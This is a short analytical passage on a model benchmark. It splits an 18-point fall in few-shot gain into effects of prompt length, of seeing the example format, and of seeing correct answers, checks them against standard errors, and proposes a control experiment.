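The few-shot gain fell from 10 points to −8, a drop of 18 points. The effect of length and layout (P − Z) fell from −1 to −9, which accounts for 8 of those points. The benefit of seeing the format and labels (R − P) fell from 7 to 0, which accounts for another 7. The benefit of correct answers (F − R) fell from 4 to 1, which accounts for only 3.

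With 1,000 questions, each of these changes has a standard error of at most about 3 points. The benchmark therefore shows that long prompts now disrupt the model and that it benefits less from the format of the examples, but it can't show that the model has become worse at learning from correct answers. The invented-rule test does provide evidence of this, because the model can still apply the rule when the prompt states it but has become much worse at inferring it from examples. Since long prompts also disrupt this model, the researcher should repeat the stated-rule test with irrelevant text in front and attribute only the remaining loss to in-context learning.
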